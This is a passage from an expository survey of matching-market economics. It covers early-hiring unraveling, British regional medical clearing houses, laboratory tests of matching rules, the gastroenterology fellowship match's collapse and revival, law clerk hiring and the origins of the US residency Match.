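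The lost efficiency came from good workers who had signed with low-quality firms before anyone knew they were good. The difference in efficiency from the comparable markets was statistically significant for the market with too many firms, but not for the market with too many workers.

Under the same theory, extra workers can hurt a firm, which never happens in a market that clears all at once. They can turn a market with too many firms into one with comparable numbers of firms and workers, which starts early hiring and leaves fewer good workers for the firms that wait.

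### Telling the explanations apart

The experiment does not show whether people sign early because they dislike risk, since cautious people and those indifferent to risk would make the same choices in all four markets. In the market with too many firms, a worker who waits does at least as well as one who signs with a low-quality firm, whatever the worker's quality turns out to be, so even a very cautious worker should refuse. In the comparable markets, even someone indifferent to risk gains on average from signing early, and a cautious person has more reason to sign.

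Researchers could use records of people's preferences to distinguish insurance contracts from the contracts in the previous section. Unlike a contract that passes the test of stochastic dominance, an insurance contract lowers the signer's chance of getting their first choice. Worker 2's chance, for example, fell from 16% to zero. But people who sign early may never submit a list to the clearing house, so researchers may not know how they ranked their options.

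Researchers can more easily observe which employers move first. In the experiment, the low-quality firms hired early and the others waited. In Roth and Xing's example, the second firm starts and the best firm has to follow. In Du and Livne's model, the early pairs appear at every level of a large market. Niederle and colleagues report that unraveling among federal judges seems to start in the Ninth Circuit, whose judges are at a slight disadvantage in competing for clerks. This fits the experiment and Roth and Xing's example better than Du and Livne's model.

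Fixed pay cannot be the only cause of unraveling, because the market for new lawyers at large American firms unraveled even though pay there was flexible. Risk aversion and competition for particular workers remain as possible causes. Roth and Xing expect competition to matter mostly at the top of a profession, where workers differ enough that a single rival firm can keep someone's pay high. Risk aversion can cause unraveling even when workers are interchangeable, so unraveling among such workers would suggest that early contracts serve as insurance.

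Simple comparisons between markets can mislead. *Market Culture* compares a dozen markets and finds that hiring is earliest where employers can make exploding offers and workers cannot go back on an acceptance. It calls this evidence only suggestive, because the markets differ in many other ways. Supply and demand are also hard to measure from outside, since a judge may receive hundreds of applications and still compete with other judges for a few dozen students.

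Roth and Xing suggest comparing university departments, which recruit in similar ways but at different times. When they wrote, marketing departments hired well before candidates finished their doctorates, economics departments hired at about that point, and mathematics departments often waited until after a postdoctoral post. The balance of supply and demand might explain the difference, but counting new doctorates would not be enough to measure supply, because not every graduate is a serious candidate for a research post. Departments can also hire experienced people from elsewhere, which makes it less urgent to secure beginners early. Roth and Xing propose testing this last idea in baseball, where changes to free agency rules altered how easily teams could sign established players. If the idea is right, those changes should affect the age at which young players turn professional and how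 much teams spend on training them.

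## British regional doctor matches and the laboratory test of them

From the late 1960s, regions of Britain's National Health Service set up clearing houses for the same kind of medical job at about the same time, but with different mechanisms. This allows a closer comparison of mechanisms than looking across professions does. Roth's *A Natural Experiment in the Organization of Entry Level Labor Markets* (1991) traced what became of these clearing houses, partly through letters from the doctors who ran them.

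A British medical graduate had to spend a year as a house officer before full registration, usually six months in medicine and six in surgery. A senior doctor, called a consultant, chose the house officer for each post, so most students needed jobs from two consultants. By the 1960s consultants were promising posts to students years ahead, and students who accepted early often regretted it. Some schools set a common date for offers, but the same problems then occurred over a shorter period. A Royal Commission reported on the problem, and the American clearing house was the obvious model. More than a dozen regional schemes followed. Nobody yet knew that the American mechanism produced stable matches, or that stability might matter, so the regions devised their own rules. Roth found exact descriptions of seven of these schemes.

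| Region and start | Rule | Always stable? | Fate by 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham, 1966 | priority by product of rankings | no | abandoned about 1981, after two relaunches |
| Newcastle, 1967 | priority by product of rankings | no | abandoned 1981 |
| Edinburgh, 1967 | priority by consultant's ranking, then student's | no | replaced about 1969 |
| Edinburgh, about 1969 | deferred acceptance | yes | in use |
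| Cardiff, about 1971 | deferred acceptance | yes, apart from some years with an extra rule | in use |
| London Hospital, 1973 | highest total of points | no | in use |
| Cambridge, 1978 | highest total of points | no | in use |

Both stable schemes lasted, and three of the five unstable ones failed. But if three of the seven schemes had failed at random, there would still have been a 2 in 7 chance that both stable ones lasted, so the way the schemes failed is better evidence than the count.

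In some regions, students and consultants could formalise a job only through the match while the scheme ran. A student and a consultant who preferred each other to their assigned partners could not sign with each other afterwards, as they could have in the United States, so they had to come to an arrangement before the match.

### The product rule

Newcastle and Birmingham scored every possible pair by multiplying the student's ranking of the consultant by the consultant's ranking of the student. If the student ranked the consultant second and the consultant ranked the student third, the product was 6. The computer first matched the pairs with a product of 1, who had ranked each other first, then the pairs with a product of 2 among the people still free, and so on. Newcastle at first broke ties by the student's ranking, and Birmingham by the consultant's.

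A market with three workers and three firms, adapted from an example by the economist Utku Ünver, is enough to show the flaw. Each firm has one place.

| | Preference list |
|---|---|
| Worker 1 | C, B, A |
| Worker 2 | B, A, C |
| Worker 3 | C, B, A |
| Firm A | 1, 3, 2 |
| Firm B | 3, 1, 2 |
| Firm C | 3, 1, 2 |

The products are as follows.

| | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
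| Firm A | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Firm B | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Firm C | 2 | 9 | 1 |

Worker 3 and firm C match first. The two pairs with a product of 2 each include one of them, so neither pair can form. The pairs with a product of 3 form next, matching worker 1 with A and worker 2 with B. But worker 1 prefers B to A, and B prefers worker 1 to worker 2, so worker 1 and B are a blocking pair. The rule doesn't match them because they rank each other second, which gives a product of 4, while a first choice paired with a third choice gives 3. Deferred acceptance would match worker 1 with B and worker 2 with A.

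If worker 1 and firm B agree beforehand to rank each other first, the product of their rankings is 1, so they are certain to match whatever the other lists contain. Each then gets a second choice instead of a third. They only have to foresee that the clearing house would otherwise not match them, whereas the early contracts in the previous sections depended on a second place to fill, uncertainty or a dislike of risk.

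Firm A submitted an honest list, but their agreement leaves it with worker 2, its third choice, instead of its first. A therefore has good reason to find a partner of its own before the next match.

Roth shows how such agreements build on one another. Suppose that a consultant's three favourite students and a student's three favourite consultants have all made private arrangements. The consultant and the student rank each other fourth, so each is now the best partner the other can get. But the product of their rankings is 16, so the consultant may be matched with his fifteenth choice if that student ranked him first, which gives a product of 15. The two therefore do best to make their own arrangement. In the end everybody can submit a list with one name, and nobody can gain by doing anything else.

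The Newcastle region had 202 posts and at most 130 graduates a year, and it never filled more than 185 posts. Consultants at outlying hospitals feared being left with nobody, so they made private deals with students, and the practice spread to the teaching hospitals. Consultants who kept to the rules often found no one left to appoint. Shortly before the region dropped the scheme, students and consultants gave the computer only a first preference in up to 80% of cases. In Birmingham, consultants who distrusted the computer promised posts to the first acceptable student who asked. Other students soon heard that certain posts had gone, and the early scramble began again.

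Newcastle's postgraduate dean blamed the scheme's failure on the shortage of graduates. But Cardiff's scheme lasted even though Cardiff also had more posts than graduates. Edinburgh had more graduates than posts, and its second scheme lasted too.

### Why pairs mattered more than larger groups

Edinburgh replaced an unstable matching rule with a stable one, which it kept. Its first scheme matched pairs in order of priority, handling all the consultants' first choices before any second choices. Roth learned little about why that scheme ended. H. R. A. Townsend, a clinical neurophysiologist who also worked part-time in the university's department of machine intelligence, designed the replacement. He had apparently learned of Gale and Shapley's algorithm through the work of two British computer scientists. Cardiff adapted his program about two years later.

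A private agreement was just as easy to carry out under the new rule, since any stable match pairs two people who rank each other first. But Roth concludes that in Edinburgh and Cardiff, the pair could not gain from agreements of the Newcastle kind. Sönmez's later theorem on pre-arranged matches qualifies this conclusion slightly, though few consultants could have foreseen the chain of rejections that makes such a contract beneficial.

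Because each student took two jobs, a stable match could fall outside the core, meaning that several students and consultants could sometimes all gain by exchanging posts. A married couple might need four jobs in two places. For some years Cardiff also limited each student to one post at the teaching hospital, and under that limit a stable match may not exist. Neither scheme broke down, and Roth infers that a clearing house can survive without withstanding coalitions of every size, because the members of a large group seldom find each other. Saving people the trouble of making offers is not enough for a clearing house to survive, since the failed schemes did that too.

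Stability within a region did not rule out deals with people outside it. A government working group reported in 1987 that employers were advertising some posts 18 months before they began, and that districts outside a matching scheme seemed to advertise early to recruit ahead of it. In Edinburgh, the few people who broke their agreement to accept the match were more often applicants from elsewhere. Roth suggested replacing the regional schemes with one national clearing house that used a stable mechanism.

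### Cambridge and the London Hospital

The two unstable schemes that survived chose a match by adding up points. In the first years of the London scheme, a first choice was worth 20 points, a second 14, a third 9 and a fourth 5. Each pair's score was the sum of the points for each partner's ranking of the other, and the computer looked for the match with the highest total. A committee then made some changes by hand.

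In the three-worker market from the section on deferred acceptance, the only stable match scores 98, with 40 for each pair of mutual favourites and 18 for worker 2 and firm 2. If workers 1 and 2 swap firms, the total rises to 108, so the London rule imposes the swap and separates two mutual favourites. This is the same swap that the six agents in an earlier section wanted to write into their contract. Cambridge used grades of A, B and C instead of full rankings and gave priority to the consultants' grades, and its rule could also separate mutual favourites.

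Roth suggests that these schemes may have lasted partly because of social pressure. Each scheme served the graduates of a single medical school, with classes of around 100, so students and consultants often knew one another. Nobody could force a London student to take the assigned post, but the official in charge wrote that declining would be "pretty bad form". Another possible reason is that private deals were less reliable, because a student and consultant who ranked each other first were not guaranteed a match unless both listed nobody else.

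Students and consultants may also have learned to adjust their lists to get acceptable results. The London official reported that in about 70% of matches, the student and consultant had ranked each other first. He took this as a sign of satisfaction, but widespread private arrangements would also produce it. Newcastle's lists looked much the same shortly before its scheme collapsed.

### The same market with two different rules

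By the late 1990s, field evidence showed that stable clearing houses tended to survive and unstable ones to fail, but there were exceptions. Two unstable schemes had survived, and Vancouver's law firms and American periodontists had left stable clearing houses. Kagel and Roth (2000), in *The Dynamics of Reorganization in Matching Markets*, therefore set up laboratory markets that differed only in the matching mechanism.

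Each session had six firms and six workers, played mostly by students from two universities in Pittsburgh. Half of each side were "high" types and half were "low", and everyone knew who was which. Participants earned about $15 for matching with a high partner and about $5 for a low one. Private tastes moved each payment up or down by as much as $1, so everyone preferred high partners to low ones but could rank partners differently within each type. Anyone left without a partner earned nothing.

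Each market had three periods. Matching cost each partner $2 in the first, $1 in the second and nothing in the third. These costs were larger than the difference between the best and worst partner within a class, so nobody would pay them just to secure a favourite. But each firm could make only one offer per period. If two firms waited until the third period and then chose the same worker, at least one of them was left unmatched, so early offers were worthwhile.

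The participants played ten markets like this. In the next fifteen, a clearing house replaced the third period, and only people who had not yet matched could use it. Three sessions used the Newcastle product rule, and three used deferred acceptance with firms proposing. Both groups read the same instructions, which did not explain how the computer would work out the match.

The product rule was risky for high types. A high firm and a high worker who rank each other third have a product of 9. If the firm ranks a low worker fourth and that worker ranks it first, their product is 4, so they match first and the firm loses about $10. Deferred acceptance never matches a high type with a low one if the high types rank each other ahead of the low types and none of them has already matched with a low type.

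The table compares the two sets of sessions. Costs are averages per market for all twelve participants together, and could not exceed $24.

| | Deferred acceptance | Product rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of early matches, markets 6–10, before the clearing house | $8.14 | $7.34 |
| Cost of early matches, markets 21–25 | $1.74 | $6.14 |
| First-period offers that high workers accepted, markets 21–25 | none | at least a third |
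| Unmatched high firms making second-period offers, markets 16–25 | just over 60% | 100% |
| Second-period offers that high workers accepted, markets 16–25 | 50% | nearly 100% |
| Blocking pairs in the final match, markets 21–25 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

Early matching increased under open bargaining, with its average cost rising from $5.46 in the first five markets to $7.74 in the next five. It fell a little as soon as either clearing house opened, mainly because the low types almost stopped matching early. Their main worry had been ending up unmatched, and nearly everyone found a partner under both mechanisms. The high types also worried about getting a low-type partner, and only they went on to behave differently under the two mechanisms.

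The records also show how the change came about, which Roth could not observe in Britain. The high firms went on making early offers much as before, although Roth had supposed that people would try a new clearing house and then judge it by the results. Some of these firms reached the clearing house only because they had failed to find a partner in time. Under deferred acceptance they usually got a high partner there, and early matching declined from market to market, whereas under the product rule some got low partners, and early matching gradually rose again. High workers learned to refuse early offers before firms learned to stop making them, so Kagel and Roth suggest that organisers, who often concentrate on employers, should pay more attention to applicants.

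The difference between the rules depended on how much a high type lost by matching with a low type. In five other sessions, a match between two high types paid $5 less, which halved that loss. The cost of early matches among high types then fell by about half as soon as either clearing house opened, with no significant trend afterwards under either rule. An unstable mechanism can therefore last when a bad match does little harm compared with the cost of signing early.

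The laboratory experiment rules out explanations that the British comparison left open. Newcastle and Edinburgh differed in size, local customs and the balance between posts and graduates, but the laboratory markets had six people on each side under either rule. Participants also knew how good each partner would be, so insurance against bad news cannot explain their early matches.

The product rule need not fail. Ünver (2001), in *Backward unraveling over time*, proves that a market of this design has an equilibrium in which nobody signs early under the product rule. In that equilibrium, high firms and high workers list only each other, so the clearing house cannot give them low partners. Kagel and Roth's participants did not reach this equilibrium. On average, high workers listed 4.5 of the six firms, but high firms listed 5.8 of the six workers, and the bad matches continued.

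### Testing the London rule

Ünver also asked whether the mechanism itself could explain why the London and Cambridge schemes had lasted. He simulated markets like Kagel and Roth's, in which agents copy successful strategies, combine them and sometimes change them at random. After 40 markets with open bargaining and 120 with a clearing house, early contracts were almost as rare under the points rules as under deferred acceptance, and the product rule did worst. The points rules achieved this because agents learned to misreport their preferences. In simulations that forced agents to submit true lists, the points rules did much worse.

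People in a laboratory did not adapt in the same way. Ünver's *On the Survival of Some Unstable Two-Sided Matching Mechanisms* reports nine sessions, three for each rule, again with ten open markets followed by fifteen with a clearing house. In the last five markets, early matches cost $0.97 more per market under the London rule than under deferred acceptance, and $1.77 more under the product rule. The two unstable rules did not differ significantly, but with only three sessions for each, a moderate difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

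The London rule also produced the worst matches. In the last ten markets, an average of 3.4 of the twelve participants had a partner of the wrong type, compared with 1.1 under the product rule and 0.4 under deferred acceptance. One reason this did not lead to more early contracts may be that such contracts were unreliable. In Ünver's random simulated markets, the London rule matched only 73% of the pairs who ranked each other first.

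Ünver repeated the simulation with the laboratory's preferences, and the London rule again did badly at first and well in the long run. That long run may be too long to explain what happened in London, because a scheme that ran twice a year, as London's did in 1974 and 1975, would need sixty years to hold 120 matches. It is also unclear how fast the simulated agents learn compared with people. In Ünver's experiment, unlike Kagel and Roth's, high firms under deferred acceptance stopped making early offers before workers began refusing them, which weakens the case for concentrating on applicants.

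In both experiments, each firm had one place and everyone knew who the good partners were, so the markets were too simple for several of the contracts in earlier sections. The experimenters also enforced early matches under both the product rule and deferred acceptance, whereas Newcastle's consultants and students had to trust each other's promises. Roth thinks they could do so because a consultant who broke his word would soon struggle to attract good students, and a young doctor would not want to offend a senior one in the same region.

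The laboratory experiments also removed the social pressure that Roth thought might have kept the London and Cambridge schemes going. A consultant at the London Hospital would have known the student who turned him down, but Kagel and Roth gave participants new identity numbers in every market so that nobody could recognise a former partner, and Ünver did the same.

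## Gastroenterology fellows and law graduates: stable clearing houses that were bypassed

The British and laboratory evidence suggests that clearing houses last when they produce stable matches, but a few stable ones have failed. The failure economists know best is American gastroenterology's clearing house, which opened, collapsed and reopened within twenty years.

An American gastroenterologist spends three years as a resident in internal medicine and then takes a fellowship, a training post in the specialty. *The Effects of a Centralized Clearinghouse on Job Placement, Wages, and Hiring* (Niederle and Roth, 2009) reports that by the early 1980s hospitals were offering fellowships years before they began, despite guidelines on dates. In 1986 the specialty joined a clearing house run by the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP), which also matches new doctors with hospitals. The clearing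 house used deferred acceptance with the hospitals proposing and ran a year before the fellowships started.

In the mid-1990s a study of the gastroenterology workforce recommended training fewer gastroenterologists. The specialty's leaders endorsed cutting the number of fellows by 25% to 50% over five years, and from the summer of 1996 fellows needed three years of training to qualify instead of two. Residents lost interest, and between 1992 and 1996 the number of applicants in the match fell by 58% while the number of positions fell by 21%. The figures come from *Unraveling Reduces Mobility in a Labor Market* (Niederle and Roth, 2003).

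| Year | Positions in the match | Applicants | Applicants per position | Advertised positions withdrawn | Positions filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 377 | 658 | 1.75 | not known | 96.6% |
| 1995 | 337 | 433 | 1.3 | 4% | 88.7% |
| 1996 | 298 | 277 | 0.9 | 4.8% | 74.8% |
| 1997 | 213 | 240 | 1.1 | 16.1% | 85% |
| 1998 | 99 | 148 | 1.5 | 44.3% | 77.8% |
| 1999 | 14 | not known | not known | 60% | not known |

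Hospitals advertised their positions in March and could withdraw them until late May. Those that withdrew had usually already agreed terms with someone. Few withdrew in 1996, but they began to do so in large numbers the next year, after a quarter of the positions in the match had gone unfilled. Each departure gave those who remained less reason to wait, and there was no match in 2000. The ratio of applicants to positions recovered after 1996, but it counts only the people and positions still in the match.

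### Which kind of shortage breaks a match

Some gastroenterologists concluded that a match works only while applicants outnumber positions. McKinney, Niederle and Roth (2004), in *The collapse of a medical labor clearinghouse*, tested this idea in the laboratory against two others. The first was that a shortage of applicants does harm only when it is sudden. The second was that employers must also notice the shortage before applicants do. Hospitals can count the applications they receive, but applicants see only how many positions hospitals advertise. In 1996 applicants had heard about the cut in positions but could not know that their own numbers had fallen even more.

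The experiment resembled Kagel and Roth's, with high and low types on each side, a cost for matching early and exploding offers. Participants played fifteen markets without a clearing house, then fifteen in which a clearing house replaced the last period.

In some sessions the numbers of firms and workers stayed fixed. Each side had three low types, and there were either equal numbers of high firms and high workers, one extra high firm, or one extra high worker. The clearing house worked about equally well in all three cases, which counts against the gastroenterologists' explanation.

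The other sessions had three high firms and four high workers until the thirtieth market, when the experimenters removed two of the high workers. Everyone learned of the change in half of these sessions, while in the rest only the firms did, and the two removed workers stayed at their screens so that nobody would notice. The table compares the high types in the five markets after the change with those in the last five markets before the clearing house opened.

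| | Everyone informed | Only firms informed |
|---|---|---|
| Matches made early, before the clearing house opened | 55% | 52% |
| Matches made early, after the shock | 24% | 47% |
| Second-period offers that high workers accepted, after the shock | 32% | 55% |

Firms made many more early offers in both groups. Workers who knew they had become scarce refused most of them, and the clearing house lost few matches. Workers who did not know accepted more than half, and early matching returned almost to its old level.

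The laboratory clearing house recovered, however. By the last five markets, about 80% of the possible matches between high types were again left to it, even where only the firms had been told of the shortage. Workers in the experiment learned from experience that they were scarce, and the clearing house was always open to them. In gastroenterology, each year brought new applicants, and by 1998 so few hospitals remained that waiting had become a poor choice even for a well-informed applicant. The experiment therefore better explains how the collapse could begin than why it continued to the end. The dates also fit loosely, because hospitals began to leave in large numbers only in 1997, after the 1996 results had revealed the shortage. The explanation requires the 1997 applicants to have been unaware of it.

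McKinney and colleagues use the result to explain why such failures are rare. Supply and demand often shift, but a shift seldom changes which side is scarce, and it does less harm when both sides can see it coming. From 1990 to 1998, the match for heart specialists always had at least 1.3 applicants per position, and the one for lung specialists at least 1.1. Infectious disease had only 0.68 to 0.92 applicants per position from 1994 to 1998, and its match survived. That match still has a shortage of applicants. Pfeiffer (2026), in *ID fellowship fill rates rise in 2026 Match*, reports 184 unfilled positions. But infectious disease is weaker evidence that a match can last through a shortage, because the specialty had left the same clearing house in 1990 and rejoined only in 1994.

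### Earlier and more local hiring

After the match ended, interviews moved earlier every year. For fellowships beginning in 2005, they took place about three months earlier than in comparable specialties that had kept a match, according to Niederle and Roth's *The Gastroenterology Fellowship Market*.

In January 2005 the two economists and Deborah Proctor, a gastroenterologist at Yale, surveyed the directors of fellowship programmes. Sixty-four of 154 replied, with larger programmes somewhat overrepresented. Of the 44 that gave dates for their offers, 11 had finished making them by 15 November, 12 had not started, and 21 were partway through. Fewer than 60% of these programmes had an offer open at any one time. A fifth of programmes said that no candidate had taken longer than an hour to reply, and 28 had sped up an offer because the candidate held another. An applicant could therefore compare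 only the programmes that were hiring that week.

The match also affected where people worked. Niederle and Roth's 2003 paper follows 9,180 doctors from residency to fellowship. The share who moved to a different hospital was 7.9 percentage points higher during the match than before it. After the collapse, it fell 9.6 points from its level in the last six match years. The share who moved to a different city rose 5.9 points and then fell 5.8. The share who moved to a different state also rose and then fell, but the fall was too small to distinguish from chance, and the data cover only three years after the collapse.

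The fall in mobility probably wasn't due to the specialty attracting more mobile people while the match ran, because the paper finds no similar fall in the same doctors' earlier move from medical school to residency. A more likely reason is that a hospital hiring early knows its own residents best and trusts them more to keep a promise made two years ahead. In models where early contracts only provide insurance, the market clears sooner but stays just as wide, so this narrowing suggests that insurance was not the only factor.

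Some hospitals liked the narrower market because a less prestigious programme could keep a talented resident who might have gone somewhere better known in a national match. A few directors therefore did not want the match back.

### Letting applicants take back an early acceptance

In the 2005 survey, 50 of 60 directors said a match would be better than the existing system if most programmes kept to it. But each feared that rival programmes would hire early, and that applicants used to exploding offers would accept. Proctor received several emails a day from directors who wanted to be sure their competitors would not cheat. She took them to mean "if they cheat, then I will too!"

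A ban on early offers is hard to enforce because only the two parties know of an offer. American graduate schools instead let a student who accepts a funded place before 15 April resign it in writing at any time until that date. A university that presses a student to accept early may therefore lose the student to a better offer. It cannot promise the place to anyone else until the student resigns, and by then other good candidates may have committed themselves elsewhere.

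Niederle, Proctor and Roth proposed to adapt this rule to the new match. Applicants who had accepted an early offer could still enter the match, listing only programmes they preferred to the one they had accepted. Getting a place through the match would release them from the earlier promise.

Roth and Xing's example in the section on insurance illustrates why this makes an early contract worthless to the employer. The second-best of three firms signs the student who currently ranks first. If the contract binds both sides, the firm expects a worker worth 3.17, compared with 2 if it waits.

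Now let the student withdraw once the final ranking is known, and let the firm return its place to the match.

1. If the student turns out best (a two-in-three chance), they leave for the best firm, and the second firm gets the second-best worker from the match, worth 2.
2. If the student turns out second-best (one in six), they stay, and the firm again gets 2.
3. If the student turns out third (one in six), they stay, and the firm is left with a worker worth 1.

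Because the firm now keeps the student only when no better firm wants them, it expects 1.83 from an early offer. It would get 2 by waiting, so it has no reason to make the offer.

The rule also removes the contract that passed the stricter test of stochastic dominance in the section on uncertain preferences. There, worker 1 and firm A both gained by signing before they knew their own preference lists. If worker 1 may withdraw, they leave for firm B in the 20% of cases where they come to prefer it. Firm A's chance of getting its first choice is then 66%, compared with 74% if it never signs, and its chance of getting its third choice is 24%, compared with 16%. Firm A would therefore not offer the contract, although worker 1 would want it.

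A programme and an applicant who are each other's first choice lose nothing under the rule, because a stable match always pairs them.

The four professional societies for gastroenterology adopted a weaker version, which lets applicants who have accepted an early position enter the match only after resigning it. They have to give up a guaranteed job before they know the result of the match. A cautious applicant may keep the early job, and a programme that expects this can still gain by offering it.

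The *Market Culture* experiment supports the choice of rule, because making acceptances non-binding was enough to prevent inefficient early hiring even when offers could still explode. Banning exploding offers also worked, but it is harder in practice because someone has to police the employers. But the experimenters deliberately kept their markets free of congestion, which was a problem when American hospitals tried leaving offers open without a clearing house in the 1940s. Many offers expired at about the same time, and by the time a hospital's offer was refused, the other candidates had taken positions elsewhere. Niederle and Roth suggest that graduate schools escape this problem because they can take a few students more or fewer, while a fellowship programme has a fixed number of positions.

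### The match since 2006

The new match first ran in June 2006 and filled 276 of 283 positions. Niederle and Roth count 121 of the 154 eligible programmes as taking part, while *The Gastroenterology Fellowship Match* (Niederle, Proctor and Roth, 2008) gives 112. Since the collapse, the NRMP had required a specialty to commit at least three quarters of its eligible programmes and positions each year, to stop a match from running after most of the market had left.

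Before the next match, in June 2007, half of the programmes began interviewing in February or later. In the last years without a match, half had started by October. A survey was answered by 68 directors on the American mainland. Only five of 58 programmes in the match had made offers before it, seven in all. Most of the early hires that directors described were researchers or had unusual circumstances, such as a post paid for by the Air Force. Directors also found interviews more relaxed, and 41% thought them better than two years earlier, while 3% thought them worse. Three of the seven programmes outside the match also made early offers, six in all, but these seven programmes were small and hired only five fellows in total.

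The match has since grown. For 2026, 1,247 applicants competed for 759 positions, up from 974 applicants and 616 positions in 2022 (Becker's ASC, *The 2026 GI fellowship match in 15 numbers*). Programmes filled 755 positions, and 38.5% of the applicants who preferred gastroenterology did not get a fellowship in it. Across all the NRMP's medical and paediatric specialties, applicant numbers and the share of positions filled rose again in the December 2026 match, according to the NRMP's *Fellowship Fill Rate and Applicant Participation Rise* (2026). The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) still says programmes should fill every position through the match or after its results come out.

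The restored match started with about two applicants per position and still had 1.64 in 2026. A sudden shortage of applicants like that of 1996 would test the withdrawal rule much harder, because programmes would again have a strong reason to hire early, and the rule would depend on applicants knowing that they could refuse or resign.

### Canadian articling students

Before they can practise, law graduates in Canada have to apprentice under an experienced lawyer, which is known as *articling*. In some provinces they found these apprenticeships through clearing houses that used deferred acceptance.

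Vancouver's law firms had left their clearing house by the late 1990s. In *The dynamics of law clerk matching*, Haruvy, Roth and Ünver (2006) include Ontario and Alberta among the markets that had adopted the design Roth and Peranson made for American doctors. Niederle and Roth (2009) report that the articling market abandoned its central match for the 2004–05 term, and they name the Law Society of Upper Canada, which regulated lawyers in Ontario, among the bodies responsible. The match that ended was evidently Ontario's, since their list of working clearing houses includes Alberta's, which began in 1993, but not Ontario's.

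The same profession in the same country therefore kept one stable clearing house and gave up at least two, so the choice of algorithm cannot explain the difference. The causes are less clear than in gastroenterology. McKinney and colleagues knew of a handful of stable matches that had closed after several successful years, but only for gastroenterology did they find evidence that the cause lay mainly inside the market. Law firms can recruit through summer jobs, as large American firms increasingly did in the late 1980s, which gives them an easy way around a match for permanent posts. It is uncertain how much this contributed in Canada.

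### Judges whom students cannot refuse

American federal judges have never used a clearing house to hire law clerks, although some lawyers have proposed one based on the medical model. Hiring kept moving earlier after a 1990 attempt to set a common date. In September 1998 the judges' governing body gave up its sixth attempt since 1978 to regulate dates. By the end of January 2000, 63% of the judges who answered a survey had finished hiring clerks for 2002, compared with 17% who had finished by January a year earlier. Many of the students they chose were in the autumn of their second year and had only first-year grades.

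The surveys in *The Market for Federal Judicial Law Clerks* (Avery, Jolls and colleagues, 2001) also found that students, unusually, felt obliged to accept a judge's offer as soon as it came. In 2000, 73% accepted their first offer, including most of those whose first offer was not from their favourite among the judges due to interview them. About 42% answered immediately. About 55% had applied to fewer judges than they otherwise would have, because they feared that a less preferred judge would make an offer first. Some judges would interview a student only if the student first promised to accept an offer. New doctors make such promises too, often insincerely, but Avery and colleagues found almost no students who had deceived a judge.

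Haruvy and colleagues tested in the laboratory how this custom would affect a clearing house. Each market had four judges, of quality 1 to 4, and four students. Students received a random grade in each of three years, and the total determined their final quality, also from 1 to 4. Each partner in a match earned the product of the two qualities, so total earnings were highest when the best judge hired the best student, the second-best judge the second-best student, and so on. Judges could hire only students who had applied to them. Students who received an offer had to accept it, and could choose only if several came in the same year.

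Some groups had no clearing house. In others, a clearing house matched everyone still free in the third year, and students could enter it even if they had not applied to any judge earlier. In a third set, the clearing house could match students only with judges they had applied to in the first two years. This last version is closest to real life, because a judge will not rank a student without an interview, and the interview gives the judge a chance to make an offer the student cannot refuse.

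In the last five of the twenty markets, only 13% of matches were made in the third year when the clearing house required earlier applications, compared with 47% across the groups that had no clearing house or one that students could enter freely. The best possible match would earn each side of the market 30 points in total. Compared with having no clearing house, the one that students could enter freely raised the average total by 0.55 points, while the one that required earlier applications lowered it by about 0.85. The weakest judge gained from the requirement, hiring better students on average than when students could wait.

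When students can enter the clearing house freely, there is one equilibrium in which nobody applies or hires before the third year and another in which everybody hires in the first. Under the custom, students must apply earlier, and the late equilibrium probably disappears, though Haruvy and colleagues do not prove this. If two judges want the same student in the second year, the less attractive judge can make an offer at once and be sure of getting the student.

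Simulated agents that learned over 500 markets behaved similarly. They made 9% of their matches in the last year under the obligation and 83% without it, so the result does not depend on people having too little time to learn. But the experimenters imposed the obligation as a rule, whereas real students accept because they think they should. The experiment cannot show how many would refuse if a clearing house gave them a good reason to wait.

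A clearing house for clerks would therefore have to deal with the custom first. Gastroenterologists could announce that an early acceptance did not bind the applicant. For the same rule to work for clerks, law students would also have to be willing to resign from a job with a federal judge, whose opinion of them may matter professionally for years.

### The judges' hiring plan

In March 2002 a large majority of federal appeals judges agreed to hire almost no clerks that autumn and to resume hiring in autumn 2003, with third-year students. From 2004 their plan set separate dates in September for applications, for arranging interviews, and for holding interviews and making offers. Judges could still make exploding offers, although the plan stated that students did not have to accept the first offer.

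Haruvy and colleagues predicted that the plan would not last, because the habits that caused early hiring remained. By 2009, according to Niederle and Roth, many judges were making offers shortly before the permitted date, and most offers were still exploding offers. Avery, Jolls and colleagues had warned in 2007 that other markets with similar rule-breaking had either returned to very early hiring or adopted a clearing house, though they thought clerkships might settle with only some judges following the plan.

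The plan broke down in 2013, when the appeals court in Washington, D.C., announced that it would stop following the plan. Judges began a trial of a new voluntary plan in 2018. It asks them to wait until the June after a student's second year and to keep every offer open for at least 48 hours, during which the student may interview with other judges. It is the first of these plans to restrict exploding offers directly. Two days are enough for a student to hear from a judge who is already interested. But a student who accepts an offer is still expected to keep the promise, so a judge who ignores the dates can still secure a clerk by moving first.

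## The US residency Match: informal promises, the All In rule and the antitrust dispute

The NRMP, which runs the clearing house that gastroenterologists rejoined in 2006, also runs a much larger one known as the Match. It places nearly all new American doctors in their first jobs, called residencies. No state will license a doctor who has not done a residency. In 2025 the Match filled 40,764 residencies, according to *Medical Mis-Match* (2026), an interim report by the majority staff of the House Judiciary Committee. To keep people in the Match, its organisers rely on rules as well as stability. They forbid hospitals and applicants to ask each other for commitments beforehand, require hospitals to fill all their places through a match, and punish anyone who refuses the result.

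### Why students chose the rule

By the 1930s American hospitals had more intern posts than students to fill them, and some sent offers by telegram to second-year students. In 1945 the medical schools agreed to release student records only on a common date, which stopped the early offers within a year. Hospitals then competed by giving students very little time to answer. When the medical schools proposed in 1949 that every offer stay open for twelve hours, the American Hospital Association thought this too long and accepted the plan only with a clause saying that no waiting period was obligatory.

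F. J. Mullin, a dean at the University of Chicago, then proposed a clearing house, and in 1951 he and John Stalnaker designed an algorithm for it. At each hospital, their rule gave priority to students who had listed it first, so a student who missed an ambitious first choice could lose the second choice too. This gave students and hospitals a reason to agree privately and then list each other first, as their British counterparts did fifteen years later. Students in Boston worked out an alternative in which a hospital held each student tentatively until a hospital the student liked better had room. This was in effect the rule that Gale and Shapley later reinvented. Students voted in large numbers to boycott the original plan, and the organisers gave way. The first Match, in 1952, had 10,400 posts for 6,000 graduating students.

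### Couples

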